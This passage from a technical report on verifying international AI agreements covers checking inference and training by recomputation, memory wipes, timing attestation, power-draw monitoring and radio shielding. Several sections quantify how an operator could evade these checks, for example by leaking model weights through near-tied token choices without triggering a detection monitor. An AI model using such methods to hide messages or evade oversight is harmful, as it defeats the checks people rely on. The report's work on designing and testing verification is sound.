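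That estimate is too low if the Verifier can also learn something from which audit failed. With one fault among 1,000 audits, the computer can choose any of 1,000 positions, which is worth about 10 bits. With ten faults, it can send

log₂ C(1000, 10) ≈ 78 bits,

where C(1000, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten audits out of 1,000. Four such rounds would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. The two sides would therefore have to base the limit on the number of audits as well as the number of faults. Wiping the computers' memory after each audit would also help, because a computer couldn't then spread one secret over many audits.

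A strict limit is difficult to apply because computers sometimes fail even when nobody has tampered with them. If ordinary equipment fails in 1% of audits, both sides should expect ten faults in 1,000 audits, and a Verifier could hide a message in those faults without exceeding the normal rate. The computers in the auditing environment would have to be far more reliable than that for a fault to be evidence of a hidden message.

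### What engineers have built

The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 15,000 times slower than the estimated traffic at the edge of the example site. They don't consider speed a serious obstacle, because researchers have built an active warden that handles 100 gigabits per second and 200,000 connections at once. But that warden assumes a single trusted owner, and it runs on a network switch that can be reprogrammed. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a warden with fixed circuits in an FPGA, which nobody has built yet.

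The auditing environment is at an earlier stage, and only related ideas have prototypes. One is TrustGuard, in which a small trusted device rechecks an untrusted processor's work before letting any output leave. Its FPGA prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that a mathematical proof of correctness may be feasible. But TrustGuard relies on a single device that everyone has to trust. Aircraft and railways have long used several computers that check each other, mostly to catch accidental failures. Their record is weaker evidence that this approach would stop sabotage, because a saboteur can look for a flaw that all the computers share.

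Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, and that the engineers' time would cost more than the parts. The demonstration could use one AI server, one FPGA-based gateway and one server for checking the results. It would test the packet rewriting, the coin flips and the hashes. Testing the whole design would also require specialists in computer and physical security to attack it once the cables, power supply and guards are in place.

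## How is recorded traffic checked against the declared workload?

The hashes from the gateway establish what data crossed the edge of the site, but not which model produced it. Checking that it was the declared model requires recomputation, which means running that model again on the recorded prompt and comparing the result with the recorded answer.

### One challenged answer

Suppose the operator declares that approved model M answered a customer's prompt on Tuesday, and the Verifier challenges the hash of that answer. The check then goes as follows:

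1. The Prover sends the prompt, the answer, the model's name and the settings it used to the auditing environment.
2. The computers there check that the records match the challenged hash.
3. They load M and confirm that the hash of its weights is on the approved list.
4. They run M once over the prompt and the answer together, which shows what M would have predicted at every position in the answer.
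5. They compare each recorded token with the one that M should have chosen.

The computers read the recorded answer instead of writing a new one, because a single different token would change the context for all the tokens after it. Reading is also faster, since the model can process all the positions in a finished text at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup of three to five times.

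The last step depends on how a model picks its words. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the serving software adds random noise so that answers vary. In one common method, the software chooses the token i with the largest value of

ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit, gᵢ is its noise and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. The software generates the noise from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed can generate the same noise, so the auditing computers should arrive at the same tokens.

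At the example site, the Prover would have to keep about 140 terabytes of answers a day, assuming 400 million tokens per second at four bytes per token.

### Why the same sum can give two results

Even an honest answer may not match exactly, because computers round their results. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

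100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

In the first order, each 0.4 is rounded away, but in the second, the two small numbers are added together first and their sum is large enough to change the result.

A GPU keeps more digits, but it adds thousands of products for each number it computes and splits the work among many circuits. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software version and often the batch size, which changes from moment to moment with customer demand. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of document-search systems, likewise found that results from PyTorch, a widely used AI library, changed with the batch size but were identical across repeated runs of the same batch.

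These differences are tiny and usually leave the chosen token unchanged. But if two tokens score 12.301 and 12.300 after the noise, a difference of 0.002 can reverse their order. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with the random noise switched off, produced 80 different answers.

A cheating operator could blame rounding for a mismatch it caused deliberately, for instance by running a model that uses less compute or by hiding a message in the model's choice of words. Researchers have tried to measure how much of a mismatch rounding alone can explain, to limit what an operator could hide within that margin, and to reproduce the rounding exactly.

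### Scoring the mismatches

Karvonen and colleagues measure how badly each recorded token loses to the token that the checking computer would have chosen. If the computer prefers token t̂ and the record contains t*, the score is

δ = (ℓ_t̂ + T · g_t̂) − (ℓ_t* + T · g_t*).

The score is zero when the tokens match and small when they were nearly tied. Rounding can't easily explain a large score. The Verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

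The tests covered two models with eight billion parameters and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion. Each set-up produced about a million tokens on H200 or A100 GPUs. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest set-ups. The table shows how much text the method needed to detect a departure from the declared set-up at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Departure from the declared set-up | Tokens needed |
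|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits, or the wrong seed | 100 to 500 on the smaller models |
| The model's working memory compressed to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 on the smaller models |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand on the smaller models; unreliable on the 30-billion model when honest runs came from mixed GPU types |

An operator can cut the number of tokens needed by also saving a fingerprint of the model's internal activations. With fingerprints, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. Detecting 8-bit working memory with near certainty required 0.3 to 7.25 bytes of fingerprint data per token, depending on the model and whether the GPUs matched. That would be 0.1 to 2.9 gigabytes per second for the example site.

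However, fingerprints can't replace the token check, because they show only that the declared model processed a text, not that the model generated it. An operator could write any text, run the declared model over it, and save valid fingerprints.

The token check requires the seed and an exact description of how the software picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model generates tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. They proposed a way to check output produced this way, but the operator might have to record more information.

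### How much could hide in the mismatches?

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to limit how much information a hacked server can leak about a model's weights through its choice of words. If the check would accept any of |A| tokens at some position, the server can convey at most log₂|A| bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Adding up the positions gives a limit on the total leak that applies to every hiding method.

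For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5% of the information the server could otherwise have sent, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1% and its introduction as 0.01%.

The limit is much less reassuring at the scale of the example site. A freely chosen token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits. If the 0.5% is a share of those bits, about 0.09 bits per token remain, or 35 megabits per second at 400 million tokens per second. This rate is close to Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for the same channel. At that rate, the operator could still send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, compared with about 19 minutes without the check. The calculation assumes that an accomplice receives every answer and that the operator uses every choice the check leaves open, so a real theft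 would be slower.

A Verifier must also decide when a series of small mismatches justifies an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that honest replays of four models mismatched on only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens, but that 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch. When they applied the token classes from Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first token marked dangerous, almost every honest series of 250 answers triggered an alarm.

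They replaced that rule with a running score for evidence. It starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch larger than a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor averages the scores for seven thresholds and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering an alarm if the traffic and software stay as they were when q was measured.

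The monitor caught an attacker who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. But the operator of the example site runs the software that uses the seed, so it can limit its hidden message to places where two tokens are nearly tied. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker of this kind sent 0.03 bits per token without being caught in 250 answers. A Verifier could examine far more than 250 answers, which might expose the leak, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that slow leaks could still carry small secrets.

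### Reproducing every bit

If auditors could replay a computation exactly, a mismatch could not be blamed on rounding. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (ICML 2026), Cankaya argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information. If the auditing computers know the order of the GPU's additions, they can repeat the additions in that order.

Cankaya ran unmodified serving software on rented Nvidia GPUs with models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. Repeated runs under the same conditions matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same type, except for some models with weights compressed to whole numbers. The software for those models let parallel circuits add to the same total in whatever order they finished, and nobody can reconstruct that order afterwards. A different software setting avoided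 the problem for one of these models.

For an exact replay, the operator has to record:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how it divided the model among GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it adds one number per step. If the software mixes prompt-reading and answer-writing in one batch, the operator also has to record each request's stage and length. The operator can save a hash of one set of numbers from the model's last layer, because an error almost anywhere earlier would change that hash.

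The auditing computers don't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU, including a four-gigabyte table of the chip's slightly inaccurate results for one operation. It reproduced parts of the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B as run on A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. In one test on an A100, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The main failure was with a 100-token text on an H100, where 37.9% of the numbers from one step differed because Nvidia's library had switched to closed code. Cankaya hasn't yet imitated chips from other makers or the mixture-of-experts designs that most leading models use.

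Exact rounding could also reveal hidden requests. If an operator adds an undeclared request to a batch of 32, the batch size becomes 33, which may change the rounding of the declared answers. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect when the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Cankaya cites an average prompt of 5,400 tokens on one large service, so the extra request could often be detected only while the model writes its answer.

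In Cankaya's tests, a replay on a different type of GPU that did not imitate the original GPU's rounding could detect a change of number format, but not a change of batch size. A replay also can't detect a change of batch size if the operator uses software that gives the same result at every batch size, as DeepSeek does for its V4 models. That software makes replays simpler, but a Verifier who wants to use batch size to detect hidden requests might have to forbid it.

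### How many answers to check

Suppose a share p of the records is false. A randomly chosen record is then genuine with probability 1 − p, and n independent choices are all genuine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this gives P ≈ 0.95. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the Verifier can say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a site with ten times the traffic needs about the same number of checks.

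But 0.1% of 200,000 GPUs is still 200 GPUs. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 19 months. To lower the limit to one GPU in 200,000, the Verifier would need about 600,000 clean checks.

Computing power is not the main obstacle to doing that many. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 answers of 6,000 tokens each, prompts included, would take

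2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. One GPU could do this in about an hour at full speed, and 600,000 checks would take an eight-GPU server about a day. Imitating the GPUs on CPUs costs more. By Cankaya's figures, 3,200 checks a day would need roughly 30 CPUs, including a tenfold allowance for the imitation. A pessimistic case, with 32,000 checks of 100,000 tokens each, would need about 4,600 if the CPUs ran at the same 60% of their top speed. (Cankaya's figure of 275 for this case leaves out the tenfold allowance and matches CPUs running at top speed.)

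The formula's assumptions matter more than the number of checks. The records have to be complete, because p is a share of the records, not of everything the chips did. Two hundred GPUs could train a secret model without creating a false record, so ruling out unrecorded work takes other evidence.

The Verifier also has to pick records at random after the hashes are fixed, so that the Prover can't predict the choice. Rinberg and colleagues make the same assumption, because a Prover that knew which answers would go unchecked could cheat only in those. If the Prover can put all its false work into a few very large records, each record's chance of being picked should be proportional to the computation it represents.

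Finally, each check has to be reliable. If a check detects a false record only half the time, the Verifier needs about 6,000 checks instead of 3,000. If it wrongly rejects 1% of honest records, 3,000 checks will produce about 30 false alarms, and even an honest operator will almost never pass every check. Exact replay helps because an honest record should always pass.

### Checking a training run

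Each step of a training run depends on the one before. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the operator saves checkpoints and commits to their hashes as it goes. It also commits to the training data, their order, the settings and the seeds. The auditing computers then load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next one and compare the results.

Suppose a run of 10²⁵ operations has 1,000 such segments and the Verifier repeats ten at random. This would take one 256-GPU unit about four and a half days. If 10% of the segments were false, the check would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one were false, the chance would be 1%, and a single segment may be enough to insert forbidden data.

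Rounding is a bigger problem in training than in inference, because a small difference at one step carries over into every later step. Cankaya tested only inference and notes that training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Some versions of this software use a fixed order, and leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. Nobody has yet published a bit-exact replay of a frontier training run on different hardware.

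*Verde* (2025) describes another way to settle disputes about training. Several parties run the same job with software that fixes the order of operations, and a referee decides between them if their results differ. In schemes of this kind, the referee can compare the parties' results at the halfway point, keep the half in which the disagreement began, and repeat. For a run of 1,024 steps, the referee can find the step where the parties diverged in ten rounds and has to recompute only that step. The scheme works only if at least one party is honest. It also requires a second party to repeat the entire run, which few rivals would pay for or allow.

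A successful replay shows that the declared data and settings turn one checkpoint into the next, but not that the operator's GPUs did this work at the declared time. Taps inside the building could help show that. Baker and colleagues suggest using the declared code to work out what data the accelerators should exchange, then comparing this with random samples of what they did exchange.

The replay can't show where the data came from, or whether somebody designed them to give the model a hidden behaviour. A file labelled as customer conversations could contain the output of a forbidden model, and the replay would still match. The auditing computers could search the data for such problems, but this means judging the content, and recomputation can't confirm that judgement. They also have to check that the first checkpoint is a freshly randomised model or an approved one. Otherwise, the operator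 could have done the forbidden training before the recorded run began.

### Proofs without the records

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a committed model produced an answer without revealing the model, even to the auditing environment. The Prover would do extra computation to generate the proof, and the Verifier could check it quickly on an ordinary computer.

The problem with cryptographic proofs of inference is the extra computation they require. In 2024, zkLLM needed 986 seconds to prepare its commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, according to Karvonen and colleagues. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a seven-billion-parameter Llama. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check. At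 that speed, one machine would need about two weeks to prove 3,000 sampled answers, which is feasible for a large company. Proving every answer would be infeasible, and leading models are far larger than the ones tested.

Newer systems are faster, but their published figures are hard to compare. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model one layer at a time and takes about 6.3 seconds on a CPU for one block of a model the size of GPT-2, released in 2019. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports 2.04 seconds on a GPU and a 30-kilobyte proof, but these figures are for one component of the proof, so the totals for a complete answer would be higher.

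Anchuri and colleagues reduce the proving time to milliseconds by giving up some certainty. The Prover commits to all the model's activations, and the Verifier follows a random path from the output back to the input, checking the arithmetic at each point. In their experiments, this check always detected models that behaved very differently from the declared one. But it doesn't prove that every step was correct, and it reveals some of the weights and activations. A rival state would therefore have to run the check inside the auditing environment, where it could also use ordinary recomputation.

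Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. The code for *zkLLMPoT*, a 2026 proposal for language models, is due to be released only after peer review, so outsiders can't yet test it. Anchuri and colleagues point out that slow proofs are easier to accept for training, because a company trains a model far less often than it uses one. Even a perfect proof would cover only the data the Prover had committed to, and it would not show where those data came from.

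### A perfect match for forbidden work

These checks test whether the Prover declared its workload accurately, so they can pass even when the workload is forbidden. Suppose an approved model designs a cyberattack in violation of the agreement. If the Prover supplies the true prompts and answers, the hashes will match and the replay will agree to the last bit.

Cankaya and colleagues separate the replay from the judgement about whether the work was allowed. That judgement requires agreed rules and a way to apply them to the contents of a conversation. A language model could do the reading, but the one Rowstron tested sometimes changed its verdict on the same code. Requests can also be ambiguous. Someone looking for a flaw in a program may want to repair it or exploit it, and the recorded tokens could be identical in both cases.

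## How could undeclared work on monitored chips be ruled out?

The operator of the 200,000-GPU site could train a secret model on the same GPUs and keep no record of it, and every recorded answer could still match its replay bit for bit. A hidden job needs computing time left over from the declared work, and memory to hold its model between turns on the GPUs. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 1.6 terabytes. A unit of 256 Nvidia H200s has 36 terabytes of GPU memory alone.

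The Verifier could check whether anything undeclared stayed in memory, whether the declared work accounts for the GPUs' time, and whether the GPUs' electricity use fits the declaration. These tests apply only to chips the Verifier knows about, so they would not reveal a second site.

### Filling the memory with random numbers

In a memory wipe, the operator overwrites everything a server has stored and then proves it. The proof works because a memory full of the Verifier's numbers has no room for anything else. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

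1. The server stops its normal work and starts a stripped-down operating system.
2. The Verifier sends a short random seed. From this seed, the server computes enough random-looking numbers to fill its memory, and stores them.
3. The Verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a deadline for each reply.
4. The Verifier compares the replies with values that it has computed from the same seed.
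5. The server reloads its usual software and the approved models.

The numbers have to be incompressible. If they followed a pattern, the server could store the pattern in a few bytes and keep a hidden model in the remaining space. They also have to be slow to recompute, because the server knows the seed. Amodo Design therefore derives each number from several others:

L(n) = H( n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ) )

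Here L(n) is the number stored at location n, p₁ to pₖ are the entries it depends on, and H is a hash function. A server that had discarded a number would have to recompute many others to get it back. The test is secure if

q < γ

where q is the number of hashes a cheating server could compute before the deadline, and γ is the smallest number it would need to restore a missing value. Amodo Design's 32-core CPU computed 40.9 million hashes per second, so a deadline of one millisecond gives q = 40,900. The engineers set γ at 65,536. That margin is modest, because a processor 1.6 times as fast would use it up.

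A server that kept 1% of its memory for something else would have a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 random requests. But this assumes that the server can't get the missing numbers from another machine or disk. Messages between machines in a data centre can take only microseconds, so a server could fetch the numbers within a millisecond. The wipe therefore has to cover all the connected machines and disks at the same time, or the operator could move data to avoid each test. The Verifier also needs to know how much memory each server has, which means inspecting servers for undeclared drives.

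### Forty-three minutes or a day

Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and then on a server with H200 GPUs. The engineers used the H200 results to estimate the time for a GB200 compute tray, the drawer that holds four GPUs in an Nvidia NVL72 rack.

| Memory | Time or amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi with 2 GB of memory | More than 1.9 GB wiped, plus an attached drive | Measured |
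| 1 TB solid-state drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| GB200 tray, without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from H200 tests |
| GB200 tray, with 15 TB of disks | Could exceed 24 hours | Scaled up from the 1 TB drive |

The 43-minute figure depends on dividing the memory into small sections. Most of the hashes are used only to compute later ones and aren't kept in memory. If 130 gigabytes of ordinary memory were treated as one section, the CPU would have to compute 9.1 trillion hashes to produce 4.4 billion stored numbers, which would take about 61 hours. Smaller sections need far fewer intermediate hashes, but they must be large enough to keep γ above q. Amodo Design's original post left out part of this security requirement, and its engineers later corrected the figures.

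The Verifier could instead send all the random data over the network, so the server wouldn't have to compute it. Amodo Design estimates that a whole rack would need 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link.

Disks are slow at sustained writing because manufacturers design them for short bursts. The test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, but after about 12 gigabytes it slowed to an unstable 70 to 180. At the advertised speed, writing 15 terabytes would take about an hour. Writing to several drives at once should help, and Amodo Design plans to test this. It is also considering layouts that keep disks outside the compute trays.

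Some memory stays unwiped because the server needs an operating system, drivers and keys to run the test. Amodo Design expects this to be less than one gigabyte. At one gigabyte per server, a 256-GPU unit would keep 32 gigabytes unwiped, enough to store the weights of a 16-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, or to train a two-billion-parameter model. Network switches also have memory, and the engineers haven't yet worked out how to wipe it.

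If the example site's servers took as long to wipe as a GB200 tray, a daily wipe that skipped the disks would reduce the site's output by 3%, the output of about 6,000 GPUs. A weekly wipe that included the disks would reduce it by about 14%, the output of 28,600 GPUs. Reloading the models would take extra time.

Each wipe would force hidden training to start again. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, one unit can do about 2.2 × 10²² operations in a day, roughly 1/450 of a training run of 10²⁵ operations. This limit holds only if the taps record everything that enters the unit after the wipe and no other route can carry a partly trained model out and back in.

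### Where the stopwatch sits

Timed tests can also check which program controls a processor. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on an Nvidia A100 without using a secret key inside the GPU. Its program computes a checksum of its own code, starting from an unpredictable number supplied by the timer. The program keeps nearly all of the GPU's circuits busy, so any added instruction should slow it down or change the result. If the correct answer arrives in time, the program takes control of the GPU and runs the user's job.

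The reference version took an average of 0.4941 seconds, and the alarm threshold was 0.4964. With one extra instruction, the shortest time was 0.4966 seconds, only about 0.2 milliseconds above the threshold. Variable network delays could easily hide a difference that small. Ivanov and colleagues put the timer on the same server's CPU, in an enclave protected by Intel's SGX, and assumed that nobody would physically attack either chip. That assumption is more suitable for a customer than for a Verifier, because researchers have since extracted SGX keys with cheap equipment. A stronger version, in which the program rewrites itself as it runs, used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, which leaves more room for extra instructions.

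An external timer avoids the dependence on SGX. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, used a separate microcontroller, connected by a serial link, to time a small ARM board. The board restores a known copy of its memory and then computes a random polynomial over it, repeatedly and in an unpredictable order. Malware can't stay in the fast memory without displacing data that the calculation needs, so it has to keep swapping data with slower memory. The total delay over P passes is at least

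P × S / B

where S is the amount of displaced data and B is the speed of the slower memory. With 500 passes, the prototype checked 192 kilobytes in about ten seconds and could detect a single added instruction.

| Test | Hardware | Position of the timer | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wipe | H200 server | Outside the server, with an assumed round trip of 1 millisecond | The Verifier knows about all the memory, and no other machine can supply the answers |
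| SAGE | A100 GPU | On the same server's CPU | SGX is secure, and nobody tampers with the GPU chip |
| TrustCheckpoints | Small ARM board | On a separate microcontroller | The timer and its link are secure, and the board's hardware is unmodified |

The ARM result doesn't show that the method would work on a GPU, because an H200 has about 700,000 times as much memory as the ARM prototype checked and runs thousands of operations in parallel. Doku and Dinda also had to disable or control other devices that could disturb the timing, and they recommend locking the processor's clock speed. At the example site, inspectors would have to confirm both conditions on hardware that the operator owns.

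### Counting tokens against capacity

Resource accounting compares the declared work with the most that the hardware could have done. Suppose both sides agree that a GPU running approved model M at full load produces 2,000 tokens per second. One unit could then produce

256 × 2,000 × 86,400 ≈ 44.2 billion tokens a day.

If the records for one day contain 40 billion tokens, about 9.6% of the unit's capacity is unexplained, equal to 25 GPUs working all day. The same gap across the whole site would equal about 19,000 GPUs, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in six days. The records therefore have to leave very little capacity unexplained before they can rule out much undeclared work.

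The agreed maximum is hard to get right. If it were set at 2,000 tokens per second but the GPUs could produce 2,400, an operator whose records showed 2,000 would appear to have no spare time, yet could use one sixth of the time for undeclared work. The true maximum changes with the model, the length of the prompts, the batch size and improvements in software. The operator also has an incentive to make the hardware look slower than it is. Baker and colleagues list predicting the best utilisation that a given job could achieve on a given cluster, along with its physical signature, as an open research problem. The accounts must also avoid counting the same operations twice, or the declared total will exceed the work the chips did.

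Even if the maximum is accurate, chips will sometimes be legitimately idle because customer demand varies. The operator could use quiet hours for memory wipes or switch off whole units. The Verifier would then need to confirm that these units were idle, which a power meter could help with.

### How much work does a kilowatt-hour represent?

Every operation uses electricity, and a meter outside the server can measure the total without relying on the operator's software. In simplified form,

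E = r · C + E₀

where E is the energy used, C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation, and E₀ covers idle power and other overheads. The Verifier measures E but wants to know C, and that requires a reliable value for r.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy used per operation on A100s varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the difference came from the number format, and the values being multiplied changed it by a further factor of about two. Even when the declared work was fixed to 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule. The same energy reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of work.

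They then calculated the largest hidden workload that a power meter could fail to rule out. Hidden work has to fit within both the uncertainty about energy and the machine time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, with declared work taking up 42% of the machine's capacity, the hidden work could equal 116% of what the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the GPU can run some number formats twice as fast. This is a cautious upper bound that real hardware may not reach, but they also constructed a case in which at least 41% stayed hidden.

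The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions Kimpson and colleagues considered, which included letting the Verifier re-run the declared work at the observed operating point. That is a large improvement, but 5.9% of the example site is 11,800 GPUs, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about ten days. The result also assumes that the declared work has been confirmed by other means. The laboratory measurements came from the GPU's own energy counter, and an external meter might do worse. A meter alone could reveal that a unit supposed to be switched off was running, but it could not verify what a busy unit was doing.

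### Recognising a workload by its current

The pattern of the current over time gives more information than the total. Training runs in repeated steps, each ending with an update to the model's weights. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe outside the chip to record 930 five-second samples of the current drawn by one H200. The samples covered 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. A classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The weight update made training particularly easy to recognise.

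Gargiulo also recorded 680 samples of training disguised as inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that the classifier detected only 48% to 88% of the training when its examples did not include the kind of disguise used. A second test that looked for individual weight updates raised this to at least 98%. Another classifier, which read the GPU's built-in sensors, detected only 43% in one case. A classifier that reliably detects ordinary training can therefore still be unreliable against an operator who tries to avoid detection.

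Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The Verifier records the current while the GPU does its declared work, and a detector later flags any current that looks different from that recording. On an H200 with a small model of 168 million parameters, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time.

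One false alarm isn't enough to estimate a rate reliably, but if 200,000 GPUs each raised one every 8.8 hours, they would produce about 545,000 a day. Reducing this to 100 a day would require each GPU to average only one every five and a half years. Combining evidence from many GPUs might allow stricter thresholds, since a large training run has to use many of them, but Kimpson tested only one GPU.

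The reference recordings are the weakest part. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of later idle time. Inspectors would notice that failure, but if the recordings contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training and still raise no alarms during declared work. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and test the finished monitor with known training jobs. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor using a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

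An alarm means only that the GPU's activity didn't match its reference. The detector reacted to ordinary scientific calculations as strongly as to training. It was also built around one model, so the results don't show whether it could tell an approved model from an unlisted one of the same design and size. That matters at the example site, where serving an unlisted model would break the declaration even if nobody trained anything.

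Metering a whole building's power would take less equipment than putting a probe on each GPU. In 2024, Meta's training of Llama 3.1 made a data centre's power draw fluctuate by tens of megawatts when thousands of GPUs changed activity together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could probably hide such swings with little loss of performance. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead describes a method that looks for the repeating pattern of training steps within the combined power draw of training and other jobs. According to Kimpson, one of its authors, the method detected training hidden in declared inference, but only in simulated power data.

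There is even less evidence for other sensors. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* is a funding proposal to test thermal cameras, microphones, and temperature and magnetic sensors on consumer GPUs, and it contains no results yet.

### Limiting signals that avoid the taps

Taps and memory wipes depend on a unit exchanging little data with the outside except through monitored cables. Radio, sound and power lines could all carry some data, and blocking every possible signal would be extremely expensive. MIRI therefore proposes limiting unmonitored signals to a few kilobits per second instead. At five kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years.

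The target is realistic because noise limits how fast any signal can carry data. The maximum rate is

R = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the defender has to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Shielding lowers S and jamming raises N. MIRI cites tests in which some existing enclosures weakened radio signals ten-billion-fold, though without the openings that AI racks need for air, power and cables.

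The example design surrounds eight NVL72 racks with a metal enclosure and adds metal sheets between the racks. A jammer inside produces noise that only the Verifier can predict, so the Verifier's sensors can subtract it and check for signals that shouldn't be there. Filters on the power cables, breaks in materials that conduct sound, and unannounced inspections address other routes that signals could take.

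MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. For 200,000 GPUs in these racks, that comes to $12 million to $52 million. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost more than the parts. At $4 million per rack, taking apart ten racks to look for hidden equipment could destroy $40 million of hardware. The proposal came from three weeks of desk research, and nobody has built the complete design. Its author expects parties to an agreement to want experts to attack a prototype before they rely on the design.

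A slow leak is less useful to an operator if the site also wipes its memory. At five kilobits per second, the operator could bring only 54 megabytes of hidden data back into a unit in a day, while 32 gigabytes might survive in unwiped memory. Reducing the unwiped memory would therefore do more to prevent hidden training than tightening the shielding. The limit is much less effective against text, because 54 megabytes is about 13 million tokens at four bytes per token. An unlisted model already running inside the unit could still send out many answers each day.

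## How soon could each approach be deployed, and can they be combined?

An operator could switch on the trusted execution environments in its newer GPUs this week. Network taps, sealed servers and an auditing environment would take longer, because engineers have built only some of the parts and nobody has run a complete system at a working data centre.

Even the TEEs are only partly ready. Nvidia's confidential mode begins with the H100, so older A100s can't use it. A conference talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, points out that CPUs, GPUs and network chips can already attest to third parties, and suggests that data centres include this ability among their security features. A company planning a new site could add it to the order. A rival state would still have to accept the vendors' keys and worry about the owner opening the servers.

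### Lead times

Few people have estimated how long the other parts would take. The table includes a figure from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China.

| Approach | Estimated wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | None, once they have access | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
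| Monitoring equipment for the proposed US–China agreement | 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| Taps on copper links | At least 1 year before manufacturing starts | *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* |
| One version of FlexHEG, fitted to existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| New features inside the accelerator | 2 to 3 years, plus the time to replace old chips | Usual length of a major redesign |

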